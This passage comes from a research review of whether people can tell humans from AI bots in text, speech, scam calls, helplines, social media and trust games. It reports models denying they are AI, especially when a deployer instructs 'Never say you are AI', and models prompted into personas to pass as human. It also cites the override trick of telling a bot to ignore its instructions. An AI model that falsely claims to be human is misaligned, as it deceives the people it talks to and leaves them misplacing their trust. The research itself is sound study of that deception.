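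The model and its prompt explain more. GPT-4-Turbo is older than any of the language models in Jones and Bergen's study. Jones and Bergen also cite another three-party test of an older model, in which judges identified the machine more than 90% of the time. In their own study, GPT-4o won only 21% of its games without a persona, and every model that passed had one.

Until recently, a person had to write that character. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that models can seem human but may be less able to work out what seeming human requires. ChatGPT 5.2 has since done both. When Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to the model and asked it for a prompt, it proposed a casual Finnish student or worker who types quickly, forgets details, dodges some questions and avoids lists. They added only an instruction to match the length of the human's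 answer, which helped the model by removing a cue, but a deployer could easily do the same.

Speech gives judges more cues than text. Li and colleagues recorded people talking to nine speech systems, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They collected 2,968 judgements from 397 listeners on these recordings, human conversations and conversations made with text-to-speech software. No system passed, and listeners took the best one for human 31% of the time. The systems were nearly as good as people at staying coherent and remembering what had been said. Flat intonation, a lack of hesitation and excessive enthusiasm revealed that they were machines. For example, one told a speaker who planned five days in Korea that this was an absolutely amazing choice.

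The listeners in this test overheard short recordings and couldn't ask questions, which made the task harder than it would be on a phone call. Li and colleagues also evened out the pauses between turns and discarded many human conversations with interruptions, which probably made the people sound more like machines. But the systems date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may have more natural intonation and hesitation, which would make them harder to detect.

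Experience with AI helped in some tests and not in others. In the speech test, the listeners most familiar with AI were right 79% of the time, compared with 64% for the least familiar. In Zhao and colleagues' study, frequent chatbot users were better at identifying GPT-5's written answers but not the human ones. In Jones and Bergen's chats, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots made a consistent difference. One possible reason is that frequent users learn how chatbots normally write and talk, but a persona prompt changes this.

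### Synthetic and cloned voices

Other experiments play people isolated clips of speech. Many studies of cloned voices find that listeners are right 60% to 80% of the time, but the results vary widely, as *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) notes. In one experiment, participants recognised a clone of a professor they knew only 37% of the time. The software used, the length of the clip and the listener's native language all affect accuracy.

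A voice clone can make listeners think they are hearing a human, and also that they are hearing a particular person. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes experiments by Barrington and colleagues in which participants judged the clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time. They correctly judged whether a voice was AI-generated only about 60% of the time. In the small listening study *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026), participants identified fully synthetic speech 8.3% of the time.

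*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether listeners could tell human from AI voices in scam calls. The researchers wrote four opening speeches for bank, tax, lottery and prize scams, and had both people and commercial speech software deliver them. The 22 listeners classified 16 clips and were right 37.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Most listeners mistook six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. They relied on pauses, filler words and emotion, but the scripts included every "uh" and "um", so both the people and the software said them.

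The study used only two human speakers and two synthetic voices, and other voices might have given a different score. Its more useful result is that listeners often mistook the human speakers for machines. A person who reads a script aloud, including the hesitations written into it, can sound artificial, as call-centre agents do to some callers.

### What a verdict of "bot" is worth

A single accuracy figure doesn't show whether people mistake bots for humans or humans for bots. Researchers therefore measure the hit rate, which is the share of bots that people call bots, separately from the false-alarm rate, which is the share of humans that people call bots. Someone who calls everybody a bot scores 100% on both, so her answers don't help distinguish bots from humans. This is an extreme case of response bias, a tendency to give one answer whatever the evidence.

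The usual measure of how well people can tell, apart from any bias, is called sensitivity and written d′:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means that someone is guessing. Response bias has its own measure, the criterion:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

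The criterion c is positive when people are reluctant to say "bot" and negative when they are quick to say it. Listeners in the speech test correctly identified 84% of the machine recordings and mistook 30% of the human ones for machines. This gives a d′ of about 1.5 and a c of about −0.2, so they could partly tell the difference and leaned slightly towards "machine". Listeners to scam calls had a d′ of about 0, which means they could tell the difference no better than about chance.

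Even people who can partly tell the difference make unreliable accusations if bots are rare. Suppose that 10% of the counterparts a customer meets are bots, that her hit rate is 60% (as in "Human or Not?") and that her false-alarm rate is 30% (as in the speech test). The share of all counterparts that are bots and that she calls bots is 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06. The share that are people and that she calls bots is 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.27. The proportion of her "bot" verdicts that are right is therefore

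0.06 / (0.06 + 0.27) = 0.06 / 0.33 ≈ 18%

More than four out of five of her accusations are against people. The next table shows the results for other shares of bots, with the same hit and false-alarm rates.

| Share of counterparts that are bots | "Bot" verdicts that are right | "Human" verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 94% |
| 40% | 57% | 72% |
| 90% | 95% | 16% |

Being more suspicious doesn't help the customer. If she lowers her standard of evidence enough to catch 80% of bots, with the same d′, her false-alarm rate rises to about 53%. When 10% of counterparts are bots, only about 14% of her "bot" verdicts are then right. As bots become more common, her "human" verdicts become the unreliable ones. When 90% of counterparts are bots, five out of six counterparts she judges human are bots.

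The middle row applies to the first version of the coat example, in which employees were right 90% of the time and the bot 60%. If the customer decides that Sam is human, the chance of a bot falls from 40% to 28%, and the chance that the answer is right is 0.72 × 0.9 + 0.28 × 0.6 ≈ 0.82. If she decides that Sam is a bot, it is about 0.73. Her expected loss from not checking is then about $18 or $27. Checking costs only $15, so she should look up the policy in either case. She has some ability to tell humans from bots, but it has no value here because it doesn't change what she should do. Trusting it too much can cost her money. If she treats "human" as certain, she puts the chance that the answer is right at 0.90, expects to lose only $10 and doesn't check.

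### Warned judges and unsuspecting customers

Unlike the judges in these tests, a customer has not been warned that she might be talking to a bot. Jones says in UC San Diego's account that the judges knew one witness was human and the other an AI. They spent the whole conversation looking for differences, and Hager and colleagues point out that the judges' hostile questions may have drawn out evidence that an ordinary chat would not contain. A customer who isn't looking for bots will probably miss more of them than the judges did.

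The judges also knew that the share of bots was exactly half. A customer has to guess this share, and the table shows that the same impression of Sam should lead her to different conclusions depending on what it is. In a small experiment by Di Maio and colleagues, seventeen people joined three-minute group chats in rooms of four without knowing how many of the others were human. They told humans from bots with a reported accuracy of 72%. But the models were small, and their messages were on average more than three times as long as people's, so the result may not hold for better bots.

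The judges also lost nothing by being wrong. The undergraduates received course credit whatever they decided, and judges in the speech test could earn only points and a place on a leaderboard. Jones and Bergen suggest that rewards for correct verdicts might make judges more discerning. A customer with $100 at stake has a reason to be careful, but more about the returns policy than about whether Sam is a human or a bot, since working that out would distract her from the policy.

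The tests were harder than ordinary life in one respect, because most of the machines were instructed to pass for human. A scammer's bot may have the same instructions, but an ordinary shop's bot usually doesn't, so the 73% for GPT-4.5 is a better guide to fraud than to customer service. A service bot may still go unnoticed, because a chat about a coat gives customers little reason to ask the questions that exposed machines in the laboratory. Few customers would send nonsense words to someone who might be an employee, or tell that person to ignore all previous instructions.

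## Suspicion and questions in everyday conversations

In ordinary life, people have to notice for themselves that they may be talking to a bot, then decide whether to say anything.

### Where people have been unsure

In its UK survey, *RealityTest*, by the UK AI Security Institute and co-authors, also asked the 62.6% of adults who had been unsure whether they were talking to a human or a bot to describe what happened. Nine in ten of these experiences involved customer service, most often with shops (29%) and banks (10%). Only 4% involved social media, and three people mentioned dating.

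Scams rarely came up, so the researchers searched Reddit for them and collected 50 threads about uncertain encounters of all kinds. Some were about false alarms. One user of the dating app Bumble complained that a match had mistaken them for an AI bot and stopped replying.

The researchers think the survey contains few scams because scams are rarer than service chats. But a survey of remembered doubts also leaves out anyone who never had one, such as the victim of a romance scammer's bot that works perfectly. It is more likely to pick up clumsy service bots, which give customers plenty of reasons to wonder. The 62.6% therefore measures how many people have noticed the ambiguity, and the number who have met a bot without realising it could be much higher.

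### What people say when they want to find out

The researchers recruited 784 participants from 49 countries, who worked in English, Spanish, French, Hindi or Mandarin. Each participant read or heard four imagined situations. In one, "Charlie" from a well-known children's charity texts from an unknown number and asks for a monthly donation. Charlie's replies are warm and arrive almost instantly. Participants then typed or recorded what they would say next to find out whether they were talking to a human or an AI, giving 3,152 responses in total.

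| What people did | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | 30.9% | "Are you human or an AI chatbot?" |
| Asked about the counterpart's life, feelings or job | 18.0% | "Are you married?" |
| Asked for something an AI might be unable to do | 10.7% | "Can we video call?" |
| Tried a trick that works on AI systems | 3.2% | Telling it to ignore its instructions and give a pancake recipe |
| Did not probe | 37.3% | "Can you tell me where you got my number from?" |

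More than a third of participants wrote nothing that would show whether they were talking to a human or a bot, although the instructions told them to find out. Some had misunderstood the task and described what they would do. Others carried on with the conversation, ended it, or asked about the organisation. Outside a study, nobody tells people to find out, so the share who ask directly is probably lower than 31%.

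In the dating, scam and social media scenarios, where a deployer has most to gain from hiding the bot, people were least likely to ask directly whether they were talking to one. The researchers suggest that a direct question might offend a real match on a dating app, and participants there more often asked for something like a video call. In the scam scenarios, participants may have focused on the money at stake rather than on whether the other party was human. That can be sensible, because a human fraudster would take a donor's money too, so it matters more whether the charity is genuine than whether Charlie is a person.

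The scenario explained only part of how people responded. A statistical model given the scenario predicted the type of response correctly 42.6% of the time, compared with 37.3% for always guessing the most common type. The participants were paid online volunteers, and most used AI every day. Those with more AI experience asked directly more often, which is another reason to expect fewer direct questions from the general public.

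### What bots answer

The researchers then put the direct questions to AI models. They gave each model a role, such as a bank's customer service agent handling an unrecognised payment, but did not tell it whether to admit to being an AI. Another language model sorted the replies into admissions, claims to be human, and replies that were neither. Its classifications closely matched those of human graders on a sample of 305 replies.

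The share of replies that admitted to being an AI ranged from 8% for Mistral Large to 92% for Claude Haiku 4.5 among the 17 text models, and from 10% to 57% among six speech models. Over the whole test, about 45% of replies admitted it, 35% claimed to be human and 20% avoided the question. Rates can differ a lot between models from the same developer. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-4o was 13%, while the rate for its later GPT-5.1 was 86%. The tests date from spring 2026, so they are a poor guide to any particular model released since.

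How often models admitted to being an AI also depended on their role. Models playing customer service agents did so in roughly 35% to 40% of replies, compared with 23% in text chats involving financial scams and 17% in those involving dating. Scams and dating were also the settings where people were least likely to ask.

The wording of the question affected whether a model admitted to being an AI more than the choice of model did. In text conversations, wording accounted for 26% of the variation and the model for 18%. In speech, the figures were 37% and 10%. Even Claude Haiku 4.5 admitted to being an AI only about 40% of the time when asked one of the least effective questions. The model's share depends on which models the researchers included, so a different set might change which factor matters more. Either way, a customer can't know which wording will work on the bot she is talking to.

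A deployer can also tell the model what to say. The researchers tested this on the three text models and three speech models that most often admitted to being an AI. Without a role, these models admitted it in 75% to 91% of replies. With a role, they did so in 52% to 78%, and adding the sentence "Never say you are AI" lowered this to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from almost 90% to below 5%. The length of the conversation before the question had no consistent effect.

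Two other tests found the same pattern. In an earlier, smaller test by the same team, described in *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026), admissions were often frequent by default, fell when the model played a role, and almost disappeared when its instructions forbade them. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) asked sixteen models with downloadable weights about their knowledge and expertise. They mentioned being an AI in more than 99% of replies under neutral instructions, but in only 36% when they played professionals. On the first question, the rate was 35% for a financial adviser and 4% for a neurosurgeon. Explicit permission to disclose raised the rate considerably, and the models still kept to their roles. So the models can answer truthfully, but whether they do depends heavily on instructions that the customer never sees.

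The coat example shows how much an answer is worth. As before, the chance of a bot is 40%, employees are right 90% of the time and the bot 60%, and a wrong answer costs the customer $100. She asks Sam, "Are you a bot?" Employees always say they are human, so if Sam admits to being a bot, she can be certain of it. The table shows her position if Sam claims to be human or changes the subject.

| How often the bot admits it when asked | Chance that Sam is a bot after no admission | Expected loss from not checking |
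|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39% | $22 |
| 40% | 29% | $19 |
| 92% | 5% | $12 |

Checking the policy costs her $15, so she can safely skip it only in the last row. The bot would have to admit what it is at least 70% of the time for its silence to change her decision. She would also have to know that rate, and a single sentence in the shop's instructions can move it from the bottom row to the top. Asking is therefore unreliable. She can believe "I'm an AI", but "I'm human" should barely change her mind unless she has good reason to think this shop's bot tells the truth.

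Gausen and colleagues want developers to build models that answer "Are you a human?" truthfully, whatever a deployer does. A deployer can more easily remove an on-screen notice, and a phone call has no screen to show one. Under their proposal, a bot could still play a maths tutor or a girlfriend. The change would move ordinary shops towards the last row of the table and support any legal duty to disclose. It would do less about fraud, since a scammer can look for a model without the safeguard. It also wouldn't help much with a hybrid service, where an employee can truthfully claim to be human while sending an answer that software wrote.

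### Counsellors taken for bots

The best evidence on the opposite mistake, taking a human for an AI, comes from the Vandrevala Foundation's crisis helpline in India, where trained human counsellors answer messages over WhatsApp. *Are you an AI?* (Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) examined 75,777 conversations from the ten months to March 2025. It used a language model to find clients who suspected that they were talking to an AI, and the model identified 1,157, or 1.5% of the total. The monthly rate rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025.

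These rates are much lower than the 62.6% in the UK survey, but they are percentages of conversations, while the survey figure is the percentage of people who had ever been unsure. If each chat independently had a 2.6% chance of raising doubt, someone would have a 65% chance of at least one doubt over 40 chats.

Nearly all of the clients' suspicions appear to have been mistaken, with two possible exceptions. First, many conversations opened with automated messages about the helpline's policies or the client's problem. The helpline labelled these messages as automated, but some clients may have had them in mind when they asked about AI, and the study did not separate these cases. More than two thirds of the suspicions arose in the first half of a conversation. Second, a few counsellors may have secretly used AI to draft replies, against the foundation's rules. The language model that labelled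 the conversations will also have made some errors.

The most common trigger was a question the counsellor hadn't answered directly (231 cases), followed by repetitive replies (188), impersonal replies (161) and slow ones (110). A counsellor handling several chats at once while following a standard safety script could easily produce all four. Slowness is an odd reason to suspect a machine, since software usually answers faster than people. The Charlie scenario used instant replies to arouse suspicion. If people treat both fast and slow replies as signs of AI, speed can't help them much in telling humans from bots.

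Of the clients who raised the subject, 250 made clear they wanted a human and two said they would prefer an AI. One client begged the counsellor not to lie. Suspicious clients were more often young and male than the helpline's clients in general. Some described AI as unhelpful, untrustworthy or lacking in empathy, so a client who mistakes a human counsellor for a machine may discount the support they receive.

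Counsellors reassured the client that they were human in 975 conversations, for example by writing "I assure you; this is not ai!" Afterwards, 55% of these clients seemed less suspicious and another 28% moved on to other matters. In the remaining 182 conversations, the counsellor steered back to the client's problem without answering. After that, 48% of clients moved on and 52% asked again, left or showed frustration.

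Shah and colleagues conclude that counsellors who offered reassurance got much better outcomes, but the logs are not enough to establish that reassurance was the cause. Counsellors chose how to respond, and they may have avoided the question more often when a client was already hostile. Those clients might have reacted badly to any reply. A fair comparison would assign reassurance or avoidance at random.

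Reassurance probably does help clients, but it is weak evidence that their counsellor is human. AI models claimed to be human in 35% of the *RealityTest* replies, so a client who relaxes after reading "this is not ai" is trusting words a bot could have written. The helpline's clients were right to relax because their counsellors were human, but relaxing after the same message from a scammer's bot would be over-trust.

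The logs also don't record doubts that clients kept to themselves. A client who silently decided that the counsellor was a bot and stopped replying would look like any other client who left. The recorded rise therefore doesn't necessarily mean that more clients had doubts. Suppose that 8% of clients had doubts throughout the period, and that the share of them who said so grew from a tenth to about a third. The recorded rate would have risen from 0.8% to about 2.6% with no increase in suspicion. Clients may well have become more willing to ask as AI became more familiar. Gausen and colleagues warn that people who are constantly exposed to bots they can't detect may become suspicious by default. The helpline figures fit that warning, but they show only that clients voiced suspicion more often.

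### Trying to prove you are human

Call-centre workers face the same suspicion by phone. Some callers shout commands at Jessica Lindsey, the American Express agent, as if she were still the automated system that sorts the calls, according to the Bloomberg report quoted in Slashdot's *Call Center Workers Are Tired of Being Mistaken for AI*. The mistake is understandable, because the callers were dealing with software a moment earlier and Lindsey's words are scripted. But they are wrong to treat either fact as evidence about who is speaking now.

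NextDraft's *Human Resources* reports that Lindsey sometimes asks callers if there is anything they would like her to say to prove that she is human. This may calm a caller, but speech software can also say things on request. Outsource Accelerator's *Call center crisis*, an industry summary, adds that agents report psychological distress. All of these accounts come from the same Bloomberg article and a handful of workers. They are good evidence of what it is like to be accused of being a bot, but they don't show how often this happens across the industry.

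Some accused people can take a convincing test. On the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, customers and fellow artists accuse illustrators of selling AI images as their own work. *But Can You Draw It Live?* (2026) describes *AI duidu*, a practice in which the two sides agree on a wager and the artist draws live. The artist demonstrates the disputed skill and has something to lose by bluffing. An agent explaining a credit card bill over the phone has no comparable skill to display, since a bot would explain the bill too.

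### "Bot" as an insult

People who call someone a bot don't always believe it. Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner (2023), in *You are a Bot!*, collected English-language Twitter replies from 2007 to 2022 that contained the word "bot", and trained a language model to pick out the accusations, of which it found more than 9 million. Up to 2016, accusers used "bot" in similar ways to words such as "software", "script" and "machine", but from 2017 the similar words included "troll", "idiot" and "moron".

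The targets changed too. In the early years, users accused accounts of being bots when they repeatedly posted the same greeting, or when they belonged to companies that answered every complaint with a stock request to send a private message. By 2021, thirteen of the twenty largest groups of accused tweets were about political disputes over subjects such as elections and vaccines. The accusations became much more abusive around 2015 to 2017, while ordinary replies on Twitter did not.

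To check the accusations, Assenmacher and colleagues used Botometer, a public tool that rates how automated a Twitter account looks on a scale from 0 to 1. Accused accounts had high scores until 2016, but the scores dropped abruptly in 2017. Before 2017, accounts with more accusers tended to score somewhat higher (a rank correlation of 0.23), but afterwards the link almost vanished (0.08). Botometer makes mistakes, so a low score doesn't prove that an account is human. But together with the change in vocabulary, the scores suggest that "bot" had largely become a way to dismiss an opponent.

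The number of accusations is an imperfect measure of suspicion, because it leaves out people who keep their doubts to themselves and includes people who only mean to insult. Some of the callers who shout at Lindsey may sincerely think she is software, and others may just be angry at the company.

Checking an account privately insults nobody, so it is a clearer sign of suspicion than an open accusation. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (Elmas, 2026) analysed Botometer's records from September 2020 to June 2023. After removing bulk searches by researchers and scripts, Elmas counted about 1.18 million checks of 834,749 accounts. Only 16.5% of these accounts scored 0.8 or more, which users conventionally read as bot-like, while 31.5% scored 0.2 or less, in the human-like range. If the scores are roughly right, most of the accounts that people were suspicious enough to check were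 human or unclear cases. This fits the earlier calculation, in which most accusations were false when bots were rare.

The checked accounts were older than the average active account, with a median age of about four years against two, and had nearly four times as many followers, contrary to the popular picture of a bot. Names ending in a long string of digits, which many people see as a sign of a bot, were barely more common among them (9.6% against 8.8%). Users checked political, promotional and cryptocurrency accounts disproportionately often, but rarely checked fans of Korean pop music, although these fans post often and repetitively. People may suspect accounts more for what they promote than for how mechanically they post, or Botometer's mainly English-speaking users may seldom come across Korean pop fans.

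Suspicion was more reliable when several people shared it. Elmas looked at accounts that at least five different users had checked on one day. Their median bot score was 0.63, compared with 0.35 for all checked accounts. By August 2026, Twitter (now X) had suspended 22.3% of them, compared with an estimated 12.9% of all checked accounts. The difference in suspension rates remained after Elmas controlled for bot scores, followers and political content. Elmas does not claim that the checks led to the suspensions, and the same behaviour may have prompted both.

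The news also affects which accounts crowds check. The largest burst of checks in the records came on 5 August 2022, when 217 users looked up Elon Musk, who was then fighting Twitter in court over how many of its accounts were bots. His account scored 0.30. A customer in a private chat with Sam can't find out whether other customers share her suspicion, so she lacks even that modest evidence.

Botometer also let users say whether they thought an account was a bot and explain why. Those who labelled an account a bot tended to cite evidence, such as how often it posted. Those who labelled it human had little to offer except their word, like the counsellors and Lindsey, and mostly said that the account was theirs or that they knew the owner.

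### Whose writing looks artificial

False alarms may affect some people more than others. Autistic writers say that teachers and colleagues mistake their work for AI output. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) describes two cases. A university professor accused of using AI to write emails attributed the accusation to being autistic. A student accused by her professor pointed to her own "formulaic" style.

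Chambers and Kelley tested whether detection software makes this mistake. They ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise the output of its GPT-2 model. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. Shorter posts were more likely to be flagged, so the researchers repeated the test on 33,216 posts cut to exactly 300 words. The detector then flagged 1.7% of posts from the autism forums and 1.2% from the general forums, a difference of about five posts per thousand.

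The result is statistically solid but small, and it comes from an old detector. The researchers had to infer who was autistic from the forum, which mixes the groups and may hide part of the difference. Some posts could also have been AI-written, which would distort the comparison if one group had more of them. The cause is unclear, because detectors tend to flag predictable wording and sentences of similar length, but the posts from autistic forums were, if anything, slightly less predictable and more varied than the others.

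None of this measures how human readers react. Chambers and Kelley mention a university admissions officer whose criteria for spotting AI essays closely resembled clinical descriptions of autistic storytelling. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for schoolwork. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white or Latino teenagers. These accusations were self-reported, and they concerned essays that the reader at least knew a student had handed in. A customer in a chat window has only the words to judge by. If she takes formal or repetitive wording as a sign of a bot, she will misjudge employees who write that way naturally or because their employers require it.

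## Trust experiments with hidden or mislabelled partners

Helpline logs and online accusations show when people voice suspicion, but not how much they rely on a partner they can't identify. A customer who is unsure whether Sam is human might rely on the answer at 0.78 if she weighs both possibilities, or at 0.90 if she assumes Sam is human. Researchers can distinguish these responses in experiments because they control both what the partner is and what participants are told about it.

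### Separating the partner from the label

If customers trust a chat agent less when they know it is a bot, they may be reacting to the word "bot" or to worse answers. To find out which, researchers pair some participants with a person and others with a machine, and tell some in each group the truth about their partner and others the opposite. They can then measure the label's effect by comparing responses to the same machine under different labels, and the effect of the partner's behaviour by comparing responses to a human and a machine under the same label.

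Labelling a partner "human" or "bot" leaves participants certain, even when the label is false. To study identity ambiguity, researchers need a third condition in which participants don't know what the partner is. They can say that the partner may be a human or a machine, which shows how people respond to doubt. They can also leave the partner's identity unmentioned, which shows what people assume by default, since participants may never think of bots. In *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions*, for example, some participants read that their opponents were "Bots" and others read only "Players", though all the opponents were bots.

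Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, give a formula for what someone should do with that doubt:

I_U = p_H × I_H + p_AI × I_AI

I_H is her impression of a sender she knows wrote a message unaided, and I_AI is her impression of a sender she knows had AI generate it. p_H and p_AI are the chances of each case. When she doesn't know which it is, the impression she should form is I_U, the average of I_H and I_AI weighted by those chances. The 0.78 in the coat example is the same kind of average, taken over reliabilities. People who respond to an unknown partner exactly as they do to a known human are acting as if p_AI were zero.

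Someone can follow this formula and still be badly calibrated. If she trusts known bots too little, her average will also be too low. To judge calibration, we also need to know how the partner behaves, which many experiments don't measure.

### Five games with ChatGPT as a possible partner

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, included the explicit version of the unknown condition in an online experiment with 3,552 people. Of these, 2,905 played five two-person games for real money:

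- In the ultimatum game, one player offers the other a share of 10 units, and the other decides the lowest offer to accept.
- In the trust game, a sender can pass 2 units to a receiver. The researchers triple them, and the receiver decides how many of the 6 to send back.
- In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.
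- In the stag hunt, cooperating pays best if the partner cooperates too.
- In the coordination game, each player picks one of five planets, and both earn more if they pick the same one.

In some cases ChatGPT made one player's decision, but that player still received the winnings, so anyone who was generous to ChatGPT was giving money to a real person. This is a strength of the design because when no person receives a bot's earnings, giving it little may not be a sign of distrust. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, participants mostly stopped caring about a machine partner's earnings when the money went to the machine or to nobody.

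Participants in the transparent groups made each decision twice, once for a human partner and once for ChatGPT. Those in the opaque groups made it once, knowing that their partner could have secretly handed the decision to ChatGPT. Dvorak and colleagues combined each participant's decisions into a payoff index, which is higher when the decisions tend to increase the players' earnings. An earlier draft, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), called it the welfare index. The index averaged 0.69 towards humans and 0.65 towards ChatGPT when chance decided whether ChatGPT took over, and 0.71 towards unknown partners. The difference between humans and ChatGPT is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between humans and unknown partners could be.

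The draft gives the results for each decision. Its percentages for known partners differ from the published ones by at most one point.

| Decision | Partner is ChatGPT | Partner is human | Partner is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends money in the trust game | 62% | 73% | 72% |
| Units returned in the trust game (out of 6) | 2.35 | 2.55 | 2.50 |
| Cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 57% | 57% |
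| Cooperates in the stag hunt | 70% | 77% | 75% |
| Picks the most popular planet | 60% | 69% | 70% |
| Units offered in the ultimatum game (out of 10) | 4.53 | 4.81 | 4.69 |

Participants handed 41% of their decisions to ChatGPT when they could do so secretly. Someone who gave each possibility its proper weight would therefore have scored about

0.59 × 0.69 + 0.41 × 0.65 ≈ 0.67

The actual score of 0.71 suggests that participants made no allowance for ChatGPT. The results for single games are less clear. In the stag hunt and in ultimatum offers, the figures for unknown partners lie between the other two and are close to the formula's result.

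Participants were aware that ChatGPT might be deciding. In a questionnaire after the games, they said they expected others to delegate, with an average answer of 2.86 on a scale from 0 to 4. Perhaps they believed this about people in general but didn't apply it to their own partner. Or perhaps they would rather be generous to a machine by mistake than mean to a person.

The design may also have exaggerated the contrast. Participants in the transparent groups made decisions about a human and ChatGPT side by side, which probably encouraged them to treat the two differently. No group dealt only with ChatGPT, and such a group might also have treated it much like a human.

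### Whether the unknown partner deserved that trust

The stag hunt is the best of the five games for judging calibration, because the right choice depends on what the partner will do. The table shows what a player earns.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner doesn't cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 8 | 1 |
| Player doesn't cooperate | 5 | 4 |

If the partner cooperates with probability q, a player who cooperates expects 8q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 7q units, and one who doesn't expects 5q + 4(1 − q) = 4 + q. Cooperating is therefore better whenever q is above one half. About three quarters of people cooperated with a human partner, so a player with a human partner could expect about 6.25 units from cooperating and 4.75 from not cooperating. ChatGPT always cooperated, so a player with ChatGPT as a partner would get 8 units from cooperating and 5 from not cooperating. Yet participants cooperated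 less often with ChatGPT than with humans. They under-trusted it, and the 30% who refused to cooperate each gave up 3 units. Participants who treated an unknown partner as human came slightly closer to the more rewarding choice, though they had no way of knowing it.

In the trust game, caution made more sense. A sender who trusts the receiver gives up 2 units and gains only if more than 2 come back. Human receivers returned about 2.5 on average, but ChatGPT often returned little, so senders were right to trust it less. Those who treated an unknown receiver as human trusted somewhat too much. This mistake cost little, since senders' average earnings fell only when ChatGPT took over at random, not when receivers chose whether to delegate.

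The same habit helped people in one game and was a mistake in another. Participants couldn't have done much better, because they got no feedback between games and had seen ChatGPT's output only on unrelated tasks. The model dated from January 2023, so its choices are a poor guide to what a current bot would do.

The prisoner's dilemma is a weaker measure of trust. Each player earns 5 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 8 and the other player earns 1. A selfish player who is certain that the partner will cooperate still earns more by defecting, 8 instead of 5. People may therefore cooperate less with ChatGPT because they feel they owe it less, even if they trust it completely.

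### Hidden delegation

Participants delegated 38% of decisions when their partner would know they had delegated and 41% when their partner wouldn't (42% in the draft). They were most willing to delegate the decision about whether to trust someone (51% openly and 55% secretly) and least willing to delegate in the stag hunt (24% and 28%). Delegating spared them from writing a justification, which probably raised all these figures.

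The increase is small, but it fits with participants rating secret delegation as slightly more appropriate than open delegation. Dvorak and colleagues suggest that people expected worse treatment if they delegated openly. The results match that expectation, as the payoff index was 0.63 towards ChatGPT when the partner had openly chosen to delegate, compared with 0.71 towards a partner who hadn't.

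They were also unlikely to get caught. The remaining 647 people in the experiment saw pairs of decisions and tried to pick out ChatGPT's. They did better than chance only in the prisoner's dilemma, where they were right 56% of the time because ChatGPT always cooperated. When they could also read the reasons for each decision, they did better than chance in four of the five games. ChatGPT's reasons were more technical than people's and often mentioned expected payoffs.

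A shop has a similar reason to leave its bot unlabelled. If customers treat an unlabelled Sam as a person, the bot gets trust that the shop's employees earned. In the first version of the coat example, a customer who does this relies on Sam at 0.90 and doesn't check the policy. Her expected loss is $22, compared with the $15 that checking costs. But the games measured how people treat a partner, while the customer has to decide whether a statement is true. She may treat Sam as politely as she would a person and still look up the deadline.

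### Cooperation when the label is false or missing

In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had participants play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a human or a bot and told them, truthfully or falsely, which it was. Repetition gives even selfish players a reason to cooperate, since a partner can punish defection in later rounds. According to Yasseri and colleagues' summary, the bots were better than people at getting participants to cooperate, but they lost this advantage when participants knew they were bots.

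According to the paper's abstract, participants kept their initial bias against bots even though the bots cooperated with them over time. They had evidence of how their partner behaved but didn't use it to adjust their trust. Falsely labelling a bot "human" led to more cooperation because participants' mistake about what their partner was offset their mistake about how bots play. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human-Machine Interactions* suggests that help-desk bots might assist people faster if they could pass as human. That holds only for good bots, because a bad bot with the same label would gain the same trust.

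A smaller study, *When Trust Collides* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), changed only the partner's label. Its 30 participants played 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a supposed human, 50 against a supposed rule-based program and 50 against a language model, but the opponent was always GPT-4 Turbo. The declared identity affected most of the measures of cooperation. These differences must have started with the label, but they may not all reflect prejudice. The model received each participant's moves and could adapt to them, so someone who defected early because of the label may have provoked defections in return. The study also had no condition in which the partner's identity was left unknown.

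More recent experiments let the players talk first, and some find little or no penalty for machines. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), 1,152 participants played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, each with a new partner and a short exchange of messages. Some played other people, and the rest played AI agents that were fair, cooperative or selfish. Participants who knew whether their partners were human or AI cooperated with fair agents about as often as with humans, but less often with cooperative or selfish agents.

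Cooperation can be a misleading measure of trust. Participants rated the cooperative agents, which kept every promise, as more trustworthy than human partners, yet cooperated less with the agents. Some participants apparently trusted the agents to cooperate and took advantage of it.

When Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment without telling participants what their partners were, the main results didn't change, and participants still responded to how the agents behaved. But no one had told these participants that a partner might be a bot, so the experiment doesn't show how people act when that doubt is explicit.

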